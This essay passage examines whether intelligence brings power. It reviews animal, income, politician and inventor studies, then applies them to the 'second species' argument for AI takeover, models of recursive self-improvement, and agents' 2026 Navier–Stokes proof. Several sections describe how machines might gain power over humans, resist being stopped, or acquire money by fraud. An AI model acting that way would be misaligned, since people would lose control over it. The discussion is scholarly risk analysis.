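Larger brains seem to help many animals stay alive. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain makes up for its heavy demands on the body by letting an animal change its behaviour when food runs short or a new danger appears. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) tested this hypothesis by comparing brain size relative to body size with yearly adult death rates in 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. Species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates, after allowing for similarities among related species and among birds in the same region.

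Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that, at the extremes, between 6% and 12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigan and 50% of spruce grouse. The ptarmigan and grouse weigh about as much as the cockatoos but have brains a third or a quarter of the size. These birds also live in different climates and breed at different rates, so brain size may not explain the whole gap. The researchers cautioned that they had no unambiguous proof that the birds survived by changing their behaviour.

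Later work mostly agrees. In *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017) found across 384 species that larger-brained birds live longer. *Slowly but Surely*, a study of primates, reports that larger brains are also associated with better survival among the young. None of this is evidence about power in Carlsmith's sense, because an animal can cope with its environment without changing it, as a cockatoo does when it finds a new source of seeds in a drought.

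### Klotz on the long-run value of intelligence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), the German researcher David Klotz questions whether intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. He argues that people rate intelligence so highly because they judge success by its products, such as technology. He suggests that a cheetah able to think about evolution might rate speed just as highly. He proposes persistence as a fairer standard because it applies equally to organisms with and without brains.

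By that standard, humans have achieved little so far. Horseshoe crabs have existed for some 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for around three billion. Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammals evolved larger brains later, as they spread into places the dinosaurs had occupied.

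Klotz's most original argument, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that the same understanding that lets a species control its surroundings also lets it destroy itself, and that no other way of living produces such a danger. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. The psychologist Justin Gregg had suggested something similar in *What's so great about human intelligence?* (2022), calling human intelligence a possibly "problematic adaptation".

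Several of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are large groups whose individual species appear and die out, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so humans are young rather than unusually short-lived. No generally intelligent species existed during any of the five great extinctions, so they provide no direct evidence about general intelligence. Klotz grants that a sufficiently advanced species might deflect an asteroid, though he calls this speculative. The idea has been less speculative since 2022, when NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Cyanobacteria are also an awkward example of a safe strategy, because the oxygen they released was poisonous to much of the life around them.

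The evidence from mammals is mixed. Klotz cites Gonzalez-Voyer and others (2016), who found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) found the opposite for extinctions during and after the last ice age. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compares 50 extinct species with 291 living ones. The living species had brains 53% larger for their body size when the comparison allowed for broad groups such as carnivores and primates, and 14% larger when it allowed for the full family tree. Body size mattered more than brain size. Since human hunters probably caused many of these extinctions, the result may mean that cleverer animals were better at avoiding people.

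Klotz acknowledges that 300,000 years is too short to settle the question and claims only that the long-run survival value of intelligence is unproven. He is probably right, but survival is different from power. He accepts that intelligence gives humans "extraordinary instrumental power", and his paradox depends on it, because a species without great power could not build a nuclear arsenal. A horseshoe crab can outlast humanity without controlling anything, so its long record is not evidence against the scaling claim.

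### Income and high office

Among people, researchers can test the claim with income, public office and invention, which are different kinds of power. Money lets a person pay others to work, public office lets a person make decisions such as where to build a road, and an invention can change what everyone is able to do.

Intelligence is only modestly linked to income. The sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined many long-term studies in *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) and found that test scores had a correlation of nearly 0.6 with later education, about 0.4 with occupational status, and about 0.2 with income. Differences in test scores therefore account for about 4% of the variation in income. AI Impacts roughly estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

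Sweden and its neighbours have better data on intelligence than most countries because their armies tested nearly every young man at about 18. Researchers can link those scores to tax records from decades later. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) did this for 59,000 Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than about 84% of men. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

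In Finland, by contrast, Terviö (2023) found in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* that the curve became steeper near the top instead of flattening. Finnish men in the top 1% of earnings scored at the 80th percentile on average, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. He, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg extended the comparison to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. According to the abstract quoted in Cowen's (2024) Marginal Revolution blog post, *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. Almost no top earners had the lowest scores, but some men with very high scores earned very little.

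Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed from Finland, so it would be unwise to conclude from the Swedish result alone that ability stops mattering among the rich. Both results are also consistent with other causes playing a large part.

Swedish politicians also score well above average. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and male members of parliament 0.84, which puts the typical member above about four men in five. The average rose at each step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor, mayor and member of parliament. These results are good evidence about power over the environment because Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and mayors have a say over local infrastructure.

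Privileged families do not explain most of the elected politicians' lead over the population, since their lead over their own brothers was 70% as large. But medical doctors and academics had higher cognitive scores than mayors and members of parliament. Politicians did better than academics on a separate leadership score, which psychologists gave after interviewing the conscripts about traits such as emotional stability and social maturity.

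In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the military scores of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, height, and traits such as persistence and initiative. But for every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 other men in management had a better combination than the median chief executive and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. The three measures explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies received.

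Adams and colleagues conclude that favourable traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. "Necessary" is too strong for cognitive ability alone, because half of these chief executives fell outside the top 17%. The figures better fit the weaker claim that high ability improves a man's chances of running a large company, though most able men never run one.

### Inventors and very able children

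Invention is more directly relevant to the claim, because a new technique can reshape land that its inventor never owned or governed. Philippe Aghion and colleagues linked Finnish military test scores to patents. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), they found that IQ accounted for 66% of the explained variation in who became an inventor, and parental education for 16%. These are shares of what their model could explain, not of all the differences between inventors and other people. For doctors and lawyers, parental education mattered most.

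Terviö reports raw rates from the same research. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. This difference is much larger than the one for income, but about 93% of the top scorers still had no patent.

Opportunity partly determines which able people become inventors. In *2022 Klein lecture parental education and invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million Finns. Parents who lived near a university were more likely to take a master's degree, for reasons largely unrelated to their children's talent. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of a parent's degree, and found that the degree greatly increased a child's chance of becoming an inventor. The effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s, apparently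 because better schooling let more children use their abilities.

Studies that follow very able children into adulthood show both the strength of the relationship and its limits. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed 1,650 Americans who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about 13. When David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on the group four decades later, in 2014, its members had together earned 681 patents and published 85 books and more than 7,500 academic articles. About 4% had permanent posts at major research universities, and 2.3% were senior executives at well-known or very large companies. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but most of the group had more ordinary careers.

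Earlier reports from the study found that even within the top 1%, children in the highest quarter were more likely to earn doctorates and obtain patents than children in the lowest quarter. This counts against the common belief that intelligence stops mattering once a person has enough of it. However, the children had taken a difficult test years early, so they probably also had ambitious parents and good schools.

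The psychologist Lewis Terman began a similar study in California in 1921, with about 1,500 children who mostly had IQs of 135 or more. Many became successful professionals, but none won a Nobel Prize. Two boys whom his testers turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. This is weak evidence against IQ tests, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 would probably have none even if its members were a hundred times more likely than average to win.

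### Selection effects and the narrow human range

Studies of successful people can hide the effect of ability. Suppose people can become chief executives either by being very clever or by inheriting the family company. The less clever chief executives will then include many heirs, and cleverness will seem to matter less for getting the job than it did. Adams and colleagues did find lower scores among chief executives from a firm's founding family. The Swedish result on top earners has a related limitation. Keuschnigg and colleagues studied how able the rich are, which may not show how much power able people gain, the subject of the scaling claim.

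People also choose what to do with their abilities. Knüpfer and colleagues suggest, according to Science Norway, that many of the most able people may not want the pressure and uncertainty of running a company. Such choices weaken the correlation between intelligence and power, even if intelligence would help these people run one. Income can also greatly understate what a person achieves. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and the rest went mainly to consumers.

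Other biases exaggerate the effect of ability. Children with educated parents tend to get higher test scores and better jobs, and some employers use exam results to choose between applicants who could do the work equally well. Comparing politicians with their brothers removes some of this bias, but most studies of income have no such control.

The correlations also depend on how much people differ. Suppose power has two unrelated parts, one due to ability and one due to everything else, such as luck and ambition. Write A for how widely the first part varies, measured by its standard deviation, and E for the second. The correlation between ability and power is then

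r = A / √(A² + E²).

If r is 0.2, E is about 4.9 times A. In a population where ability varies ten times as much and everything else stays the same, the correlation would be about 0.9, even though each extra unit of ability brings as much power as before. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very strong one across a wider range of minds.

This calculation shows only what is possible. It assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line outside the human range. Data on people cannot settle whether it does, and the comparison of elephants with gnats gives little reason to expect a straight line across species.

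AI Impacts questions whether the human range is narrow. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which predicts who will win. Grace cites guesses that an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. If those guesses are right, the range among humans is large compared with the gap between random play and an amateur. Computers also took about four decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997.

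Chess is a counterexample, but practice explains much of the gap between a grandmaster and a beginner, who may be equally intelligent. People also vary more in some abilities than in others. They differ enormously at chess, but nearly every child learns to speak, so we can learn little about the effects of language from correlations among people, such as those behind *g*.

### Comparisons between countries

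Differences between countries are large, but their causes are hard to separate from their effects. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries' scores on international mathematics and science tests for school pupils with their economic growth from 1960 to 2000. In *The Knowledge Capital of Nations* (2015), they report that a country whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points faster a year. Over 40 years, that would more than double its income relative to a country with the lower scores. Test scores predicted growth much better than years of schooling did.

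Rich countries can also afford better schools, food and medicine, so growth may raise scores instead. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to separate these explanations by studying immigrants to the United States. Immigrants who had gone to school in countries with high scores earned more, but immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools did not. This suggests that schools matter, and that culture or inherited ability does not explain the whole pattern. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye objected in 2017 that the link between scores and growth is much weaker when researchers compare scores with later growth, as they should if skills cause growth. These tests measure what pupils have learned, which is only part of general intelligence.

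The psychologist Richard Lynn claimed to have measured the average IQ of nations. He and Tatu Vanhanen used the figures in *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002) to argue that differences in intelligence explain much of the difference in national wealth. The data have serious defects. Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of 185 countries and guessed the rest from neighbouring countries. Some samples were tiny or unrepresentative. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a home in Spain for people with developmental disabilities.

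In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed studies of test scores in sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn had left out many with higher scores, without a consistent rule. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain, so a gap between two countries may reflect schooling, health or familiarity with tests. Lynn's figures are too unreliable to support any conclusion about whether more intelligent nations have more power.

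## The argument applied to machines, without recursive self-improvement

Many arguments about the danger of AI start from the fact that humans dominate other animals. The explanation given is intelligence, and the conclusion is that machines more intelligent than humans could dominate humans in turn. This assumes that power keeps rising with intelligence above the human range. Data on animals and people cannot show whether it does.

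### The second species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo calls the reasoning the second species argument and sets it out in four premises.

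Ngo's premises begin with machines and leave the claim about humans in the background. With that claim added from Bostrom and Carlsmith, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans control the fate of other animals mainly because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build machines much more intelligent than humans.
3. Greater intelligence would enable those machines to gain power over humans, as it enabled humans to gain power over animals.
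4. The machines will pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
5. Those goals will conflict with what people want.
6. People will fail to stop the machines from pursuing them.

If all six premises are true, humans lose control of their future.

Only premise 1 is about humans alone. Premise 2 is a forecast about machines, and premise 3 applies the human case to them, which requires the scaling claim to hold above the human range. The first three premises show only that machines could take control. Whether they would try depends on their goals, which premises 4 and 5 cover. Ngo makes the same point about people, whose success also required a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". He was most confident that people will build much more intelligent machines, and least confident that the machines will have large-scale goals.

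Carlsmith argues that such goals are likely to cause trouble because power helps with almost any objective. A capable machine with the wrong objective might resist people's attempts to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Grace doubts that useful machines need such goals. A system could behave like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable but has no interest in controlling everything else. Similarly, a player who only wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources.

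Some writers state premise 1 as fact. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, holds that intelligence "bestowed us dominion over the planet". Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". One of his reasons is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence how machines develop and what powers they receive. This is a good objection to premises 5 and 6, but it doesn't address premise 3.

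### What recursive self-improvement adds

None of the six premises mentions recursive self-improvement. It matters for how quickly machine ability rises, and how far. In a simple model, ability I grows at the rate

dI/dt = c · I^r,

where c is a constant and r measures how strongly existing ability speeds up further gains. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and ability becomes infinite after 1/[c(r − 1)I₀^(r − 1)] years, where I₀ is the ability at the start. In the table, ability starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a year.

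| r | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |

With r = 2, ability becomes infinite after ten years. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, researchers who use such models generally expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a famous example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and population growth had begun to slow decades before. Kremer's model of population has the same form, with r = 2, so humans had a runaway feedback loop of their own for a long time, through growth in the number of people while their brains stayed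 much the same.

Ord shows where self-improvement enters the mathematics. Economists often write the rate of technical progress as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1, so growth cannot run away. If AI systems do the research, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, then L is the amount of computing power multiplied by A. The exponent on A becomes 1 − β + λ, which is above 1 only if λ is greater than β.

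In this model, recursive self-improvement adds λ to the exponent. Without self-improvement, technology still eventually passes any given level as long as people keep working on it, but it takes longer.

Ord adds that feedback takes time, because somebody or something has to design and train each new system. If this "generation time" never falls below some minimum, ability cannot become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. It can still grow faster than exponentially. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, computers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Real engineers would eventually be unable to build the next chip factory any faster.

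AI companies already report that their systems speed up research, but nobody knows whether the feedback is strong enough to cause runaway growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but the possibility plausible. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran many simulations with different plausible inputs, and growth ran away in 49% of them. Runaway growth requires the return on making automated research more efficient to exceed 1, and the estimate was 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome also depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they are a poor substitute, automating the researchers is not enough to start an explosion.

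These estimates matter mainly for premise 6 and don't affect the explanation of why humans became powerful. Ord argues that fast self-improvement could make AI capabilities grow faster than safety research and public understanding, and that a single badly directed system could corrupt all its successors. People would also have less chance to learn from moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones arrived.

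### Human evolution as evidence about self-improvement

Some writers have used human evolution to estimate r in the growth equation, although the equation does not explain human power. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it far outpaced everyone else. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

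Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never took over any industry. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

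Hanson's argument is close to the theory of the collective brain. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed. He attributed the difference to how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, and how much each success helps with the next. Hanson also pointed out that farming and industry had spread widely because information leaked, so no single group kept the benefits to itself. The same could happen with AI, unless one developer kept its methods secret or moved too fast for others to copy.

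Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then tried to work out what human evolution implies about the returns on improving a mind. He compares such improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads to an average of k more. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first self-sustaining man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the output doubled every two minutes.

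Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He reads the fossil record as showing that ability rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate under constant pressure from natural selection. A mind that used its own intelligence, rather than natural selection, to improve itself should therefore improve at an increasing rate.

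In the growth equation, the exponent r depends on whether intelligence rose steadily in the past or "slightly faster". Suppose that each unit of effort raises ability by c · I^s. If evolution supplies effort at a constant rate, a steady rise means that s = 0. A self-improving mind supplies effort in proportion to its own ability, which adds 1 to the exponent, so r = s + 1. A steady rise in the past would therefore imply r = 1, which is exponential growth, and a slightly accelerating rise would imply that r is above 1. We cannot tell from fossils which occurred, because nobody can measure how well *Homo erectus* reasoned. Yudkowsky also grants that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which could produce an accelerating rise even if the returns on each unit of effort did not increase.

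His other evidence is that humans have no close rivals. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up, just as many species have evolved poisons of similar strength. But humans did have a close rival in the Neanderthals until about 40,000 years ago. Human brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is enough to reject the view that every small gain in intelligence requires an enormously larger brain. But the evidence from evolution is too weak to show that r is above 1.

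### Speed, copying, knowledge and coordination

Machines could gain large advantages over people without improving themselves. Bostrom lists several separately from his scenario of a self-improving "seed AI". The first is speed, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Speed helps only where thinking is the slow part of the work. A fast machine would still have to wait for a crop to grow or a drug to take effect. Yudkowsky observes that mathematicians are limited mainly by how fast they think, but that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He adds that most laboratories shut overnight, which suggests that researchers limit the work more than equipment does.

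Copying may matter more, because a person needs about twenty years to become a trained engineer, whereas a new copy of a machine starts with all the original's knowledge. Using this advantage requires enough computing power to run the copies. The copies also need to try different things, since people who copy perfectly in Henrich's model keep every skill but never improve one.

Many copies may also be a poor substitute for one better mind. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Simple economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible.

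Machines can also read most of what humanity has written. To use it fully, they need the knowledge that people never wrote down, or the chance to acquire it through practice. An AI system that relied on the diaries of Burke and Wills, for example, would have prepared nardoo as badly as they did. Grace mentions the know-how built into a factory, which even the owner may not be able to describe.

*Limits to Learning*, an online forum post, takes this objection further, arguing that no mind can do something unprecedented without trial and error. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but only because it could generate unlimited practice games, and no such simulator exists for taking over the world. This is a strong argument against expecting complicated plans to work the first time. But machines can also experiment, and thousands of copies could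 share the results. The post goes too far in concluding that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". Dean and colleagues' results suggest a larger difference, since some children solved the puzzle box alone and nearly every chimpanzee failed.

The last of these advantages is better coordination. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played chess against Garry Kasparov over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. They played far better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky attributes the loss to the slowness of speech, since nobody could analyse a position and then transfer that understanding to a hundred teammates. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.

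Machines might be able to share a whole skill exactly, but to cooperate they would also need compatible goals, which copying does not guarantee. Two copies of the same system would work against each other if rival companies gave them opposite instructions. Identical copies may also make the same mistakes, so a million of them could agree on a bad plan.

### Grace's objection from shared knowledge

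Grace argues that the second species argument is wrong about where human power comes from. She grants that intellect helps, but thinks people are powerful because they share their small discoveries and save them up. Bob, her average modern American, has more power than the Stone Age genius Alice because he inherits these discoveries. He also lives among people who coordinate through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. In Grace's view, human-level intelligence without this inheritance produces "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". A machine as clever as a person would be as weak as Alice unless it could use what society has built.

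She then supposes that the machine has everything Bob has. If it were twice as clever as any human, it would earn more and buy a larger share of the same technology as everyone else, but its technology would not be twice as good. She thinks people who expect more are confusing what one human can do with what a human society can do. The Manhattan Project had 100,000 workers, and von Neumann's arrival did not shorten it to an afternoon. Anyone who expects a machine slightly cleverer than one person to build even better weapons is therefore "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

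That figure assumes that people's abilities add up, which is true of only some work. Grace gives an exception in a footnote. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then humanity as a whole cannot solve it either, and a machine only slightly better than the best mathematician could do something that all of humanity could not. The comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore works better for building factories than for finding a proof or a flaw in a code.

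Grace's third step concerns social position. A person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay, elect or listen to them. Machines may have no legal rights, and their owners may sell their work and keep the money. Even excellent work would then give a machine little power of its own, though it might use the work to gain some influence, for example by writing advertisements that also serve its own goals. People also have reason to distrust a system whose values they cannot check, and may prefer a slightly worse worker whom they understand.

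This argument is about what people choose to allow, so it mainly challenges premise 6. It is weaker if companies give machines money, accounts and authority because it is profitable. A machine might also get some of these by fraud or theft, without legal rights.

The philosopher Neil Levy reached a similar view in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), arguing that intelligence was necessary for human success but not sufficient. He calls the opposing view the "Martian model", after a film in which a stranded astronaut survives by scientific ingenuity. In an experiment he cites, adults showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with the toothed side of a rake, though many sweets slipped between the teeth. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat edge, but the children tended to copy the adults. Levy takes this as a sign that, for humans, copying local methods has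 usually worked better than reasoning.

Levy accepts that machines could develop cumulative culture and eventually do it better than people. He still expects them to have a reason to keep humans around, because groups think better when their members disagree, and humans would add variety. This is the weakest part of his case. He concedes that machines might get enough variety by training many different systems. They might also need only a few people, and only if they valued accurate beliefs more than other uses of the space and energy humans take up.

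In *Better without AI*, David Chapman objects that writers on AI risk rarely explain which powers superintelligence would bring, or how. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, then gained power through cultural evolution without getting any cleverer. He exaggerates the early weakness of humans, since hunter-gatherers had spread over most of the habitable land and probably helped to wipe out many large animals before anyone farmed. But he is right about the long delay, which counts against the claim that intelligence quickly produces power.

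In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because intelligence differs from power, capable systems can be stopped from gaining dangerous amounts of power. One way is to limit what the systems can do without human approval. They prefer this to concentrating on giving the systems good goals, as they think many researchers do because they assume very capable systems will inevitably become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to become more powerful by using AI. Grace likewise suggests comparing an independent machine with a person who has the best available tools, because that person may be nearly as capable.

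### Replies to the objection

Grace herself gives one of the best replies to her objection. Her "best guess" is that machines will easily surpass people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If human power came from shared knowledge and cooperation, machines may be better placed to compete than the argument from individual intelligence implies. She concedes that her objection may make little difference to the outcome.

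This also answers much of Chapman's point about the delay. Early humans took thousands of generations to discover farming, writing and metalworking, which shows that a clever species can remain weak when it has little knowledge to inherit. A machine would not have to repeat that history, because it could start with the results.

Yudkowsky argues that human civilisation is also less formidable than its size suggests. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years at school, sleep every night and devote much of the working day to other things. They have to put their ideas into words, which their colleagues must then interpret. Humanity therefore applies only a tiny fraction of its brainpower to any one problem. He suspects that an ordinary research project could afford enough computing power to match that fraction, though nobody knows how much it would take to match even one scientist's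 thinking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the case for machine advantages in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They emphasise that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, that a trained system can be copied immediately, and that there is no reason to expect evolution to have produced the best possible mind. They regard an intelligence explosion as possible, but these advantages do not depend on one. The book is more convincing when it argues that better minds than ours can exist than when it argues that such a mind could easily turn its abilities into power.

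Grace also argues that the case for AI risk proves too much, because it would apply equally to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from most people's, and together their employees can do far more than any individual. They cause harm, but people do not usually expect them to end human control of the future. Carlsmith replies that corporations consist of humans, which limits their abilities and gives them partly human values. A company made entirely of machines would lack both restraints. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that the size and organisation of a group matter as much as the intelligence of its members.

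### Three versions of the argument

Grace's objection largely defeats the version with one slightly superior mind. A single machine somewhat cleverer than the best human would have no more power than a very talented person with the same money and contacts, except in fields where one brilliant discovery is enough. This version most needs recursive self-improvement, because only rapid further gains could make one such machine more powerful than a whole society. If r is below 1, or if each new system takes months to build, other people and machines have time to copy its methods or shut it down.

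The version of the argument with many copies is much stronger. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system as able as a good engineer, each at ten times human speed. In a year they would do as much thinking as ten million engineers. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, the copies could match its 300,000 person-years of work in about 11 days. But most of the project's workers were building and running factories, so the copies might finish their calculations and then wait years for the uranium. They would also need an enormous amount of computing power, which their owners could switch off.

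This version most closely resembles what made humans powerful, because it relies on a large population that shares what it learns. It therefore remains plausible even if Henrich and Grace are right that individual intelligence mattered less in human history than Bostrom thought. Grace accepts that machines as capable as "a million 21st Century human civilizations" could probably take over the world, and that machines whose combined abilities only slightly exceed von Neumann's probably could not. Much then depends on how many copies exist, how much of their work serves their own goals, and how much access people give them.

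The third version, in which people build a vastly superior mind through ordinary research, does not need self-improvement either. Human researchers can keep making better systems even when each improvement is harder than the last. Carlsmith points out that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, so human ability is unlikely to be the highest possible. But this version relies heavily on premise 3, because it requires power to keep rising with intelligence far beyond the level of any mind yet observed. Some problems leave little room to do better. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and even a perfect forecaster could not predict the weather far ahead.

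The gain that separated humans from chimpanzees may also have been a one-time event. If language allowed knowledge to accumulate, no later species or machine can gain as much by crossing that threshold again. Deutsch similarly thinks humans can already grasp anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky answers that many people never manage to learn linear algebra, and that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold. He gives good reasons to expect minds better than ours, but he cannot show that they would gain as much power over humans as humans have over chimpanzees.

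Slow progress would also make premise 6 harder to defend, because people would have years to learn how weaker systems fail and to restrict them before building stronger ones. But companies and governments could also become dependent on machines during those years, and might hand over a great deal of power before any machine tried to take it.

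## What AI agents have done so far

Humans have large brains, skilled hands, long childhoods and inherited knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their power to reshape the environment. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 offer a comparison because they can reason about many subjects and draw on much of what people have written, but have no hands or childhood. The best evidence comes from AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a search engine or a programming environment.

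AI agents can provide evidence of how much thought and written records can achieve without a body, which is relevant to the premise that greater intelligence would give machines power over people. They are not evidence of what intelligence achieves without culture, because people trained them on human writing. Grace's Stone Age genius, by contrast, had hands but little knowledge to inherit.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

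The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms and shrinks, and its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so at that point the equations no longer describe them.

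About 10,000 agents working together found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. They worked for less than 880,000 agent-hours in total, because OpenAI moved many of them over from other problems partway through. That upper limit equals 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year, or about a century for a single agent running day and night.

The agents also worked fast, producing about 130 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, at a rate of at least 30 words a second each. Much of this text was probably false starts, so an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a mathematician's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. At the public price software developer Simon Willison used for his own estimate, the tokens would cost about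 $6.5 million, or some $15,000 for each of the 440 working years.

The number of agents only partly explains the success. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a similar problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as a person works in two and a half years. OpenAI was using a new model, which it describes as significantly more capable than its publicly sold GPT-6 Astra, and it switched to a further trained version during the work. Nobody has reported giving the problem to 10,000 copies of a weaker model, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model's ability.

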